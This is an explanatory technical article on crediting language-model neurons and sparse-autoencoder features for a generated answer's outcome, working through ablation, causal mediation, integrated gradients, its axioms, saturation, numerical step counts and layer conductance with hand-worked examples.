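# Crediting neurons and features with a model's final outcome: path-integrated gradients and generated sequences

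## Neurons, features, generated text and the question of credit

An attribution method gives each part of a neural network an attribution score, which measures how much that part contributed to something the network produced. Early methods scored inputs, such as the pixels that led an image classifier to the label "dog". Later methods score the intermediate values that the network computes between input and output. For language models, researchers have mostly explained one prediction, the next word. But a model that works through a mathematics problem produces several hundred words, and researchers often want to explain why the final answer was right or wrong.

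GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics questions, includes this word problem. Carlos spends $90 to plant a lemon tree. Each year the tree bears seven lemons, which sell for $1.50 each, and costs $3 in water and feed. How many years pass before he starts to make money? The yearly profit is $7.50, so Carlos breaks even after 12 years and is ahead after 13. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcome to Representation*, gave this problem to Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model for mathematics, and it answered 12. The model's answers to GSM8K questions average about 320 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Suppose it had written about 300 tokens and finished on 13 instead. A neuron in layer 20 would have taken some value at each of those tokens. How much of the credit for the right answer would belong to that neuron?

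### Hidden units

A hidden unit is any one number that a network computes between its input and its output, and its activation is the value it takes on a given input at a given token position. Transformer language models compute these numbers in layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each layer then adds its output to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes as the sum of the original vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Each layer has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works at each position separately and contains the neurons.

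An MLP neuron computes its activation by taking a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and applying a nonlinear function. It then multiplies a fixed direction by that activation and adds the result back into the stream. In the Qwen models, the activation is instead the product of two weighted sums, only one of which passes through the nonlinear function. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists 28 layers for the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, with 1,536 numbers in the residual stream and 8,960 MLP neurons per layer. That makes 250,880 neurons, and about 75 million neuron activations over a 300-token answer.

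The literature uses "neuron" loosely. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) applies it to any single coordinate of any activation vector. The neurons that Li and colleagues score are coordinates of the residual stream, 1,536 per layer, not MLP neurons. An MLP neuron has its own nonlinear function, which distinguishes it from its neighbours. The residual stream has no such preferred axes. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the stream, and the weights around it to match, would not change the model's behaviour. A score for coordinate 712 of the stream is therefore a score for an axis that the architecture does not single out, though training may still have given it a role.

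Neurons have a drawback of their own, which is that many respond to several unrelated things. Mueller and colleagues give the example of one that reacts to capitalised words, animal names and one-digit numbers, and for which no sensible label exists. The usual explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so spreads them over overlapping directions. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover those directions. It is a second, much simpler network, trained on the activation vectors of the first, and it rewrites each vector x as

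x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + b + ε

Here v₁, v₂ and so on are the dictionary features, which are fixed directions, and f₁, f₂ and so on are their activations on this particular x, nearly all of them zero. The term b is a constant vector, and ε is the error, the part of x that the dictionary does not reproduce. Training rewards a close reconstruction and penalises the use of many features at once. In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 features for the model Qwen3-1.7B, with about 80 or 160 features active at a typical token.

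With the error term included, the equation is exact, so a researcher can substitute the right-hand side for x inside the running model without changing its behaviour, and then treat each feature activation as another hidden unit. However, some of the credit may go to ε, where it explains nothing. In the SAEs used in *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024), the error accounted for 1–15% of the variance in x. But variance is a poor guide to importance. In experiments by He and colleagues, allowing more active features barely changed the share of variance explained, yet it generally improved the model's predictions when the model ran on the reconstructions alone. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) reports that a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from x, so the error isn't just noise.

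Whether features are a better unit than neurons is an open question. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE features do, and that about a hundred neurons are enough to control whether a verb agrees with its subject.

### Text produced one token at a time

After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream at the current position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one drawn at random according to the probabilities (sampling). It appends that token to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The sequence of generated tokens is called a trajectory.

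A trajectory's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditioned on everything before that token. Multiplying hundreds of probabilities is awkward, so researchers work with log-probabilities, which add. If each of 300 tokens had probability 0.98, the trajectory's log-probability would be 300 × ln 0.98, or about −6.1, which is a probability of roughly 0.2%. Even a model that assigns one token a probability near 1 at every step will therefore seldom produce the same long answer twice under sampling, and many different trajectories can end on 13.

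An outcome is a single number that someone assigns to the finished trajectory. Li and colleagues mostly use 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, though their definition allows other numbers, such as the length of the answer. The outcome doesn't show which of the three hundred tokens were responsible for it.

The answer to the lemon-tree problem depends on whether the profit must exceed zero or may equal it. If the model gives "≥" a probability of 0.52 and ">" a probability of 0.48 at the deciding token, greedy decoding writes "≥" and the working leads to the wrong answer, 12. A neuron that shifts three percentage points from "≥" to ">" barely changes the next-token probabilities, but it corrects the final answer, because the model computes every later token from a text that now contains ">". If the split were 0.90 to 0.10, the same shift would change nothing under greedy decoding,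 though it would make the right answer slightly more frequent under sampling.

### Being active, having influence, being needed

People who say that a neuron "matters for reasoning" may mean that it is active when the model reasons, that the output responds to small changes in it, or that the model would fail without it. A neuron can have any one of these properties without the others.

Activity is the easiest to measure, and many studies only look for features that are much more active on worked solutions than on other text. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this method in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they took the 100 features with the largest difference in activation. They then inserted a few of the tokens that most strongly activate each feature, such as "wait" or "but", into text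 that contained no reasoning. This activated between 45% and 90% of the features, depending on the combination. For the remaining features, a language model wrote further counterexamples, including paraphrases of real reasoning that did not activate the feature. The result means that the features' activity is no evidence that they play a part in the model's reasoning, although they may still do so.

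*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) shows more directly that what activates a feature can differ from what the feature makes the model write. One feature in layer 8 of a Gemma 2 model is active on the word "primary". Raising its activation moderately while the model writes has no visible effect, and raising it a lot yields the word "school" over and over, as if each word followed "primary". A feature in layer 22 activates on words that have nothing to do with hair, but raising it produces a fluent sentence about a girl and her messy hair. In a sample of 100 features from every layer, Arad and colleagues rarely found one that scored high both on matching its input and on promoting the corresponding words in the output. Features that scored high on the first measure were mostly in early layers, and those that scored high on the second were mostly in late layers.

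The gradient of an output with respect to an activation measures sensitivity, the rate at which the output changes as the activation changes by a very small amount. If the gradient is 0.2, raising the activation by 0.01 raises the output by about 0.002. Testing whether a unit is needed requires a large change, and the gradient at a single point can mislead about the effect of such a change. Suppose an output rises with a neuron's activation until the output reaches 1, then stays flat. A neuron far out on the flat part has a gradient of zero, although switching it off would lower the output from 1 to 0. Conversely, a neuron whose activation is already zero may have a steep gradient, but switching it off changes nothing.

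### Removing a unit, and what it costs

Ablation means replacing a unit's activation with a fixed value, such as zero or the unit's average over many inputs, and seeing what changes. A related procedure substitutes the unit's activation on a different, carefully chosen input.

Such tests are based on causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) applied to the neurons of language models in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*. In their analogy, a drug causes headaches, so patients take aspirin, which itself affects their health. Part of the drug's effect is direct and part runs through the aspirin, the mediator. In a language model, the neuron is the mediator. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a he-to-she ratio of 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio was 13.1. To find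 how much of this change passes through one neuron, one keeps "nurse" in the sentence, sets only that neuron to the value it takes with "man", and computes the ratio again. The resulting change is the neuron's indirect effect.

For a unit a, an input x and any measured output m, Marks and colleagues write it as

IE = m(x | do(a = a′)) − m(x)

where "do" indicates that the experimenter has forced the unit to the value a′ and let everything downstream follow. (Mueller and colleagues subtract the other way round, so that the sign flips from paper to paper.) The definition carries over to long answers without trouble. Let m be the outcome, hold the neuron at a′ at every token, have the model write a fresh answer, and mark it. If the model samples, m is the average outcome over many answers.

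Measuring the effect of removing a neuron is the most direct reading of the question "what did the neuron in layer 20 do for the answer", but it doesn't divide up credit. If two neurons are both indispensable, removing either one loses the whole answer, so their effects add up to twice the total to be explained. If either can stand in for the other, removing them one at a time shows no effect, and both appear to contribute nothing. Mueller and colleagues cite several studies where this second case occurred: after one attention head (a separately computed part of an attention block) was ablated, other heads compensated. Testing pairs would reveal such cases, but 250,880 neurons form about 31 billion pairs.

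In *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023) judged neuron-by-neuron tests impractical for models with billions of parameters, even for short arithmetic answers. With a long answer, testing each neuron requires generating a new trajectory. At one second per answer, testing every neuron of the 1.5-billion-parameter model takes nearly three days for a single question under greedy decoding. Sampling takes far longer. Each outcome is either 0 or 1, so distinguishing a one-percentage-point change in accuracy from chance requires on the order of ten thousand answers per neuron. Li and colleagues call the direct approach computationally prohibitive for long reasoning, and these figures support that judgment.

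Gradients are attractive because the computation they require hardly depends on the number of units. One backward pass, as used in training, yields the gradient of an output with respect to every hidden unit. Multiplying each gradient by the intended change in activation, a′ − a, gives an estimate of the indirect effect. For a neuron with activation 3 and gradient 0.2, the estimated effect of setting it to zero is −0.6. Marks and colleagues need two forward passes and one backward pass to estimate the effects of all units for a pair of inputs, whereas the exact calculation needs a separate forward pass for each unit. Mueller and colleagues note that such estimates are not, strictly speaking, causal, since no unit has actually been set to a new value, and that they are not always accurate.

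Plain gradients fail, for example, when a neuron is on the flat part of its curve. The standard remedy is integrated gradients, which average the gradient along a path from a baseline activation to the actual one. The lemon tree example has a further difficulty, because choosing a token is a discrete step and no gradient can pass from a right-or-wrong mark on the finished text back through three hundred such choices to layer 20. Li and colleagues get around this with policy gradients, a reinforcement learning technique that needs only the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens and the final mark.

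## How integrating gradients along a path divides up an output

### Where a single gradient misleads

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, illustrate a problem with plain gradients using a small network that computes y = 2x and then z = max(y, 1). They write that at the input x = 1, with x = 0 as the baseline, z has saturated at 1, so its gradient with respect to y is zero even though z depends on y. But at x = 1, y is 2, so z is 2 and its gradient with respect to y is 1. The function is flat only where y is below 1, for instance at x = 0.25, where y is 0.5 and z is 1. Since z is also 1 at the baseline, the unit has not changed the output up to that point, and a score of zero is correct.

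The example works with z = min(y, 1), which is presumably the intended function. The table compares the two functions. Its last two columns give the usual gradient-based estimate (slope times activation) and the actual change in z from the baseline.

| Function | x | y | z | Slope of z in y | Slope × y | Change in z since x = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max(y, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
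| max(y, 1) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| min(y, 1) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| min(y, 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In the last row the gradient vanishes although the unit is responsible for the whole output. The second row has the opposite error, an estimate twice the true change. This overshoot can be far worse. If the output is max(y − 1, 0) and y is 1.01, the output is 0.01, the slope is 1 and the estimate is 1.01, about a hundred times too large. (Dhamdhere and colleagues make this point too, with a y just below 1, where the slope is actually zero.)

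Both errors come from using the slope at one point instead of the average slope over the whole stretch from baseline to actual value. When x goes from 0 to 1, y goes from 0 to 2, and each function has a slope of 1 for half of that stretch and 0 for the other half. The average slope is 0.5, and multiplying it by the change in y gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, the right answer in both cases.

### The formula, and why the scores add up

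Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, turned this average into a general method for scoring a network's inputs, such as pixels. Let F be the output of interest, x = (x₁, …, xₙ) the actual input and x′ the baseline. The integrated gradient of coordinate i is

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, every coordinate moves simultaneously along a straight line from its baseline value to its actual value. The integral is the average gradient along this path, and the factor in front is how far the coordinate moves. The same formula applies to hidden units, with activations in place of inputs, but there is more than one reasonable path in that case.

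Completeness follows in two steps. Write g(α) for the output at the point α of the way along the line, so that g(0) = F(x′) and g(1) = F(x). By the chain rule, the rate at which the output changes along the line is the sum of each coordinate's gradient times that coordinate's speed:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∂F/∂xᵢ

We then integrate both sides from 0 to 1. The left side becomes g(1) − g(0), which is F(x) − F(x′), by the fundamental theorem of calculus. Integrating the right side term by term gives the sum of the integrated gradients. So the scores add up to the output at the actual point minus the output at the baseline.

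The argument needs gradients to exist almost everywhere along the line. Networks with kinks usually satisfy this, because the line crosses each kink at a single point. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception, F = max(x₁, x₂). The line from (0, 0) to (1, 1) runs along this function's kink for its entire length, so the integrated gradients are undefined. Software will still return numbers in this case, but they depend on how it assigns gradients at ties.

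The path doesn't have to be a straight line. Any smooth or piecewise smooth path from x′ to x gives scores with the same total, and Sundararajan and colleagues call methods that use such paths path methods. The individual scores, however, can depend heavily on the path. For example, let F = x₁²x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3), so the output rises from 0 to 12. On the straight line, the coordinates are 2α and 3α. The gradient in x₁ is 2x₁x₂ = 12α², which averages 4 over the line, and multiplying by the distance 2 gives a score of 8. The gradient in x₂ is x₁² = 4α², which averages 4/3, and multiplying by the distance 3 gives a score of 4.

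| Way of scoring | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the end point × value | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Setting each to zero separately | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| Straight line (integrated gradients) | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| Raise x₁ first, then x₂ | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Raise x₂ first, then x₁ | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Average of the two orders | 6 | 6 | 12 |

The last four rows all satisfy completeness. When x₁ moves first, x₂ is still zero, so the output doesn't change until x₂ moves, and x₂ gets credit for the full rise of 12. When x₂ moves first, x₁ gets all the credit. The straight line gives x₁ two thirds because x₁ enters the product twice and x₂ once. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that, for a product of powers of the variables measured from the baseline, the straight line gives each variable a share proportional to its exponent. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ the shares are 100/101 and 1/101, whereas averaging over the two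 orders gives each variable one half.

### The axioms, and a debt to economics

Many divisions of the output satisfy completeness, so the case for the straight-line path depends on other properties, which Sundararajan and colleagues state as axioms.

Sensitivity has two parts. First, if the actual input and the baseline differ in only one coordinate and their outputs differ, that coordinate must get a non-zero score. The plain gradient violates this in the last row of the first table. Second, if the function doesn't depend on a coordinate, that coordinate must get a score of zero. Later papers call this second condition "dummy".

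Implementation invariance requires networks that compute the same function to get the same scores, however they are wired. For example, the networks ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)), where ReLU(a) is max(a, 0), give the same output for every input. With a baseline of zero and an input of (3, 1), both output 1, and integrated gradients assign 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in both. Two older techniques, DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, give different scores for the two networks. They pass finite differences backwards through the layers instead of gradients. Finite differences do not in general obey the chain rule, so the scores depend on the intermediate steps.

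Linearity means that if an output is a weighted sum of two others, its scores are the same weighted sum of their scores. This is useful for generated text because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. A unit's score for the answer's log-probability is therefore the sum of its scores for the individual tokens, if the path is the same for all of them.

The last axiom is symmetry. Two variables must receive equal scores if swapping them never changes the function and they have equal baselines and equal actual values. Symmetry rules out paths like the orders in the table above, which raise one variable before the other. For the symmetric function x₁x₂, such a path gives all the credit to the variable raised last.

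Economists had studied the same problem for decades. Suppose several towns share a water system, and F is the cost of meeting their demands. A rule that Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published in 1974 charges each town its demand times the marginal cost of its water, averaged as all demands grow in proportion from zero to their actual levels. This is the formula for integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge the earlier work. The averaging over orders in the table gives the Shapley value, a different rule from the same literature. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the Shapley value also satisfies the axioms, if averages over several paths are allowed, and that the choice between the two methods is somewhat subjective. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients credit the whole output to x₁, the variable that limits it, while the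 Shapley value credits half to each variable.

Their practical objection to the Shapley value is the computation it requires, since n inputs have n! orders and following even one order takes n runs of the network. They also suspect that the points where it evaluates the network, with some inputs at their baseline and the rest at their actual values, are often unlike anything in the training data.

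### Is the method unique?

The 2017 paper also argued that the axioms single out integrated gradients, but both parts of its argument turned out to be faulty. The first part cited a theorem about sharing costs, which Eric Friedman had proved in 2004, to claim that only path methods satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness. The second part claimed that, among methods that use a single path, only the straight line preserves symmetry.

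Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, showed that Friedman's theorem does not carry over to neural networks. In his setting, costs never fall when demand rises and nobody's share is negative. A neural network's output can fall when an input rises, so attribution scores must be allowed to be negative, and this admits methods that the theorem had ruled out by assumption, including those whose paths double back. For example, let F = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and actual values (1, 1). A path that goes to (1, 0) and then to (1, 1) gives x₁ a score of 0 and x₂ a score of 1. Suppose the path then goes once round the square, through (0, 1), (0, 0) and (1, 0), back to (1, 1). The score for x₁ drops by 1 as x₁ falls with x₂ at 1, and does not recover as x₁ rises with x₂ at 0. The score for x₂ increases by 1. The final scores are −1 and 2, which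 add up correctly, and the other axioms in the claim hold as well. But the negative score for x₁ makes no sense, because raising x₁ never lowers F anywhere on the square.

They fixed this by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no score be negative if the output never falls as the coordinates move from baseline towards their actual values. They prove that the methods satisfying this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy are exactly the averages over paths that never double back. Integrated gradients and the Shapley value both belong to this family.

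In 2021, Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found the fault in the second part, as Lundstrom and Razaviyayn recount. The symmetry axiom applies only when two variables have equal baselines and equal actual values, so a path can run straight in those cases, bend in all others, and still preserve symmetry. To exclude such paths, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn add affine scale invariance, which requires scores to stay the same when a variable changes units, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius. This forces the path to keep the same shape for every input and baseline. The straight line is then the only path that preserves symmetry and never doubles back.

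They also prove characterisations that don't assume a single path, and so rule out the Shapley value too. One assumes proportionality, which means that when the output depends only on the sum of the inputs and the baseline is zero, each score must be proportional to its input. This is natural when the inputs are dollars in a common fund. They admit that it looks less natural for a neural network, and they doubt that any one attribution method is best for all purposes. There are now several sound proofs that integrated gradients is unique, but each depends on an assumption that a reader may reasonably reject.

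### Saturation after integration

Averaging gradients along the path gives the unit in min(y, 1) nonzero credit, because the average includes the part of the path where z was still rising. It also includes the flat part, which does no harm in that example because the gradient there is exactly zero. But in a real network with many inputs, the output can be flat along the path while the individual gradients are large.

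Suppose two pixels each move from 0 to 1. Over the first 30% of the path, the output rises from 0 to 1, and this part of the integral adds 0.6 to the first pixel's score and 0.4 to the second's. Over the remaining 70%, the gradient is +5 for the first pixel and −5 for the second. The two effects cancel, so the output stays at 1, but the first pixel's score rises by 3.5 and the second's falls by 3.5. The final scores are 4.1 and −3.1. They add up to the total change in the output, 1, as they should, but they reflect almost entirely the part of the path where the output did not change.

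In *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) found this pattern in three image classifiers. For each of 2,500 images, they located the point on the path where the output had completed 90% of its total change, and computed the integral separately before and after it. In Inception-v3, that point came on average 28% of the way along the path. The later part of the integral accounts for a tenth of the change in output, but its vector of scores was about 2.5 times as long as the earlier part's in Inception-v3, and more than 1.7 times as long in the other two networks. When they split the path at 99% of the change instead, the later part's vector was still longer in two of the three networks.

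The two parts also emphasized different pixels. In Inception-v3, their cosine similarity was 0.26 (1 would mean the same direction, 0 no relation). The full integrated gradients had a similarity of 0.88 with the flat part and 0.63 with the rising part, so most of what a user sees in the final map comes from the stretch where the output barely changes.

This would be harmless if the gradients in the flat part carried good information, since two pixels may really pull the output in opposite directions. Miglani and colleagues tested this by blanking pixels in order of their scores, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measuring the gap between the two curves of the model's output, which is larger for a better ranking. For Inception-v3 the gap was 0.284 with scores from the rising part alone, 0.249 with the full integral and 0.157 with the flat part. The order was the same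 in the other two networks, and scores from the rising part also changed least when the researchers added a little noise to the image. So dropping the flat part helps, though the improvement over ordinary integrated gradients is modest. However, as Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017, the output in a blanking test may drop simply because the network has never seen images with holes in them.

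*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) similarly argues that gradients are informative in the region where the output changes and low-quality in the saturated region. In its main illustration, the gradient at a single point 2% of the way along the path is enough to produce an explanation that looks excellent.

Another response is to change the path. Kapishnikov, Venugopalan and colleagues (2021), in *Guided Integrated Gradients*, trace the noise to places where the gradient is large but points away from the direction of the path. For one image, the output hardly changed over the last 70% of the straight line, while the gradients remained large. Such gradients tend to be correlated from one point to the next, so they accumulate instead of averaging out. Their method starts at the baseline and, at each step, moves only the 10% of pixels with the smallest gradients among those that haven't yet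 reached their final values. Pixels with large gradients are moved later, when those gradients may have shrunk.

They report that this beats related methods in nearly every experiment, and completeness still holds in theory because it holds on any path. However, the path now depends on the model, so two outputs of the same network can have different paths, and linearity no longer follows. Each step also depends on the one before, so the gradients for one image can't be computed in parallel. The path can also pass through regions unlike any real image. Kapishnikov and colleagues can limit this by forcing the path through fixed points on the straight line, but adding more of these points brings back the noise that the method was meant to avoid.

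### Probability, log-probability or logit

How much of the path is flat also depends on which output we explain. A language model's last layer produces a number for each token, called its logit, and the softmax function converts these logits into probabilities. A token's probability is e raised to its logit, divided by the sum of e raised to each token's logit.

In the lemon-tree problem, assume that only ">" and "≥" have appreciable probability. If the logit of ">" minus that of "≥" rises steadily from 0 to 6 along the path, the probability of ">" rises from 0.5 to 0.998. Halfway along, the logit difference is 3, but the probability is already 0.953 and has completed 91% of its rise, because the softmax adds saturation of its own.

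A unit's influence on an unlikely token is easier to see in the token's log-probability than in its probability. When a model chooses between two tokens and gives one of them probability p, the slope of p with respect to the logit difference is p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the token is either nearly certain or very unlikely. The slope of log p is 1 − p, which is close to zero only when the token is nearly certain. If p is 0.001, a unit that slightly raises the logit difference raises log p by almost the same amount, but raises p by only about a thousandth of that amount.

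Dhamdhere and colleagues compute their scores on logits, as do Miglani and colleagues in their main experiments. Using a single logit can credit units for a change that doesn't affect the probabilities. If every logit rises by 5, the probabilities stay the same, but the method still divides the chosen logit's increase among the units. The difference between two logits avoids this problem but leaves out all other tokens. The logarithm of the probability takes every token into account.

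The extra saturation can help. Miglani and colleagues note that when p approaches 1, the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the gradients in the flat part of the path, which cause the noise. If the output instead levels off at a moderate probability, the factor stays large there and can give the flat part more weight than before.

The choice of output matters little in some applications. In *What Drives Representation Steering?*, Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026) used integrated gradients to find which connections inside a language model make it refuse requests when a fixed vector is added to its activations. They compared two outputs: the logit difference between the tokens preferred with and without the vector, and a measure of how far the whole probability distribution had moved from one state towards the other. Connections chosen with either measure reproduced the effect about equally well. This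 is evidence about the ranking of large groups of connections, and the scores of individual units may still differ between the two measures.

### How many steps

No one can solve the integral exactly for a large language model, so in practice a program averages the gradient at m points along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues divide the path into m equal steps and take the gradient at the far end of each. One can also use the near end or the middle. These are the results for F = x₁²x₂, where the scores should add up to 12.

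| Steps | Near end | Far end | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.88 | 16.88 | 11.81 |
| 8 | 9.84 | 14.34 | 11.95 |
| 16 | 10.90 | 13.15 | 11.99 |

Doubling the number of steps roughly halves the error of the two endpoint rules and quarters that of the midpoint rule. Cheng and colleagues therefore adopt the midpoint rule, which requires no extra computation, and use ten steps. This advantage depends on the gradient changing smoothly. If the gradient jumps along the path, as it does at the kink of min(y, 1), the midpoint rule's error in general shrinks no faster than that of the other two.

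*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (Swain and Singhi, 2024) derives an approximate bound on the error of the near-end rule. Each step adds at most half its squared length times the rate at which the gradient is changing there, so the points should be closer together where the gradient changes quickly. On Inception-v3 with a black baseline, this happens about a tenth of the way along the path, where the image becomes bright enough for the network to recognise. With evenly spaced points, the total of the scores missed its target by an average of 71% with 16 steps, 37% with 32, 17% with 64 and 6.6% with 128. Placing the points according to the bound reduced the error to 40% with 16 steps but made almost no difference with 128 (6.5%).

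Sundararajan and colleagues originally advised that 20 to 300 steps bring the total within 5% of its target, and that users should check this and add steps if it fails. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model. In *The Impact of Integration Step on Integrated Gradients*, Makino, Asazuma and colleagues (2024) tested the advice on BERT and RoBERTa, two families of language models that they had trained to classify short texts, using 100 texts for each combination of model and dataset. With the larger BERT model and news articles, about 60 of the texts came within 5% in 100 steps or fewer, and 98 did so within 1,000. In each of the twelve combinations, 95 to 100 texts came within 5% in 1,000 steps or fewer.

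The remaining few had large errors, with some totals off by more than 700% even with 5,000 steps. Adding steps didn't reliably help. For one text, the error was largest with 270 steps and smallest with 870, and it rose and fell in between. Makino and colleagues attribute this to the gradient, which is close to zero along most of the path and very large in a narrow interval whose position varies from text to text. Whether a given set of points hits the interval is partly luck. Some of the extreme percentages may instead arise because the error is divided by the change in output. When a text's output hardly differs from the baseline's, even a small absolute error gives a very large percentage.

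They recommend increasing the number of steps for each text until the error falls below a chosen limit. This is sensible, but because the error fluctuates, a run can pass the check by chance and then fail it with more steps. Requiring the scores themselves to have stopped changing would be safer. They also found that simple sums consistently beat Gauss–Legendre integration, a more sophisticated rule that excels on smooth curves. Sharp spikes would explain this result. However, their printed formula for the rule puts the weights in the wrong place, so the comparison is informative only if their code was right.

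Exact integration is possible for networks built entirely from piecewise linear parts. According to Swain and Singhi, it takes about 14,000 gradients per image for large models. It can't be used for transformers because attention and layer normalisation aren't piecewise linear.

### A correct total with wrong shares

Completeness is a single equation, but a network has thousands of inputs or units. Adding 100 to one score and subtracting 100 from another does not change the total. Comparing the total with its target, the check users run most often, therefore detects only errors that do not cancel. Swain and Singhi show that the gap between the computed total and its target can never exceed the summed errors of the individual scores, and it may be much smaller. In the texts that Makino and colleagues inspected, the errors were concentrated on a few words, so one of those words could have a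 badly wrong score even when the gap in the total was moderate.

Attributions computed along the adaptive path of Kapishnikov and colleagues can add up to a total far from the one theory predicts. In Swain and Singhi's measurements, the total missed the target by 79% with 16 steps and by 61% with 128, while the straight-line path missed by 6.6% with 128. Swain and Singhi suggest that changing the number or placement of the points also changes the path, so extra steps don't simply refine the same integral.

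Even when the integrals are exact, a small change in the input can greatly change the individual shares. For max(x₁, x₂) with a baseline of zero, the straight-line path gives all the credit to the larger variable. That is x₁ at (1, 0.99) and x₂ at (0.99, 1), so a change of 0.01 in each variable moves the whole score from one to the other. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that integrated gradients can be this unstable in networks whose gradient jumps, as it does here where x₁ = x₂, and that they are stable when the gradient changes smoothly. *IG2* (2024) criticizes the smaller variable's zero share and gets a non-zero one by changing both the path and the baseline, which becomes (0, 1). Whether that is an improvement depends on what the score is for. At (1, 0.99), removing only the smaller variable doesn't change the output, which supports a share of zero, but if the larger variable is removed,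 the smaller one still supplies nearly the whole output.

Experiments can't always settle such disputes. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to separate faults in the attribution method from odd behaviour by the model and the effects of unnatural inputs. Even x₁²x₂, which is fully known, presents a difficulty. Setting either variable to zero reduces the output from 12 to 0, and no further measurement will show whether 8 and 4 or 6 and 6 is the right division.

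## From inputs to hidden units: three paths and three different scores

A researcher can set a pixel directly, but the layers below a hidden unit compute its activation, and the unit shares its layer with many others. There are three common ways to move a hidden unit from its baseline activation to its actual one: change the input gradually and let all the hidden activations change with it, move all the activations of one layer along a straight line, or move a single unit while the rest of its layer keeps its actual values. The published formulas for these methods look similar, but the scores can differ a lot.

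A network small enough to work through by hand shows how much the scores can differ. Its input is one number, x. Its hidden layer has two units, h₁ = x and h₂ = x², and its output is F = h₁h₂. As x goes from 0 to 1, so do both units and the output. The table gives the scores for each procedure and for internal influence, a related measure that leaves out part of the formula.

| What moves | Score of h₁ | Score of h₂ | Sum |
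|---|---|---|---|
| The input (conductance) | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| The whole layer, in a straight line | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| One unit alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| The input, averaging the gradient only (internal influence) | 1/3 | 1/2 | 5/6 |

### Moving the input

Dhamdhere and colleagues start from the integrated gradients of the input. By the chain rule, the gradient of the output with respect to input i is a sum with one term for each unit in a hidden layer, ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ. They keep the term for one unit, integrate it as before, and add up the results over all inputs. They call the total the unit's conductance:

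Cond(hⱼ) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) × ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂hⱼ × ∂hⱼ/∂xᵢ dα

Both gradients are evaluated at the input x′ + α(x − x′). The example has only one input. For h₁, the gradient ∂F/∂h₁ is h₂, or x², and ∂h₁/∂x is 1, so the conductance is the integral of x² from 0 to 1, which is 1/3. For h₂, the two gradients are x and 2x, so the conductance is the integral of 2x² from 0 to 1, which is 2/3.

Conductance satisfies completeness in each layer separately. The scores in layer 5 add up to the whole change in the output, and so do the scores in layer 6, so adding scores across layers counts the same credit more than once. Completeness also requires that everything passing from input to output go through the layer's units. The MLP neurons of one transformer layer don't meet this requirement because the residual stream carries information past them, so their scores alone generally don't add up to the whole change.

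Computing the formula as written requires the gradient of every hidden unit with respect to every input. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that this scaled badly, so they limited one of their experiments to 100 images. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) proved in three steps that most of this computation is unnecessary.

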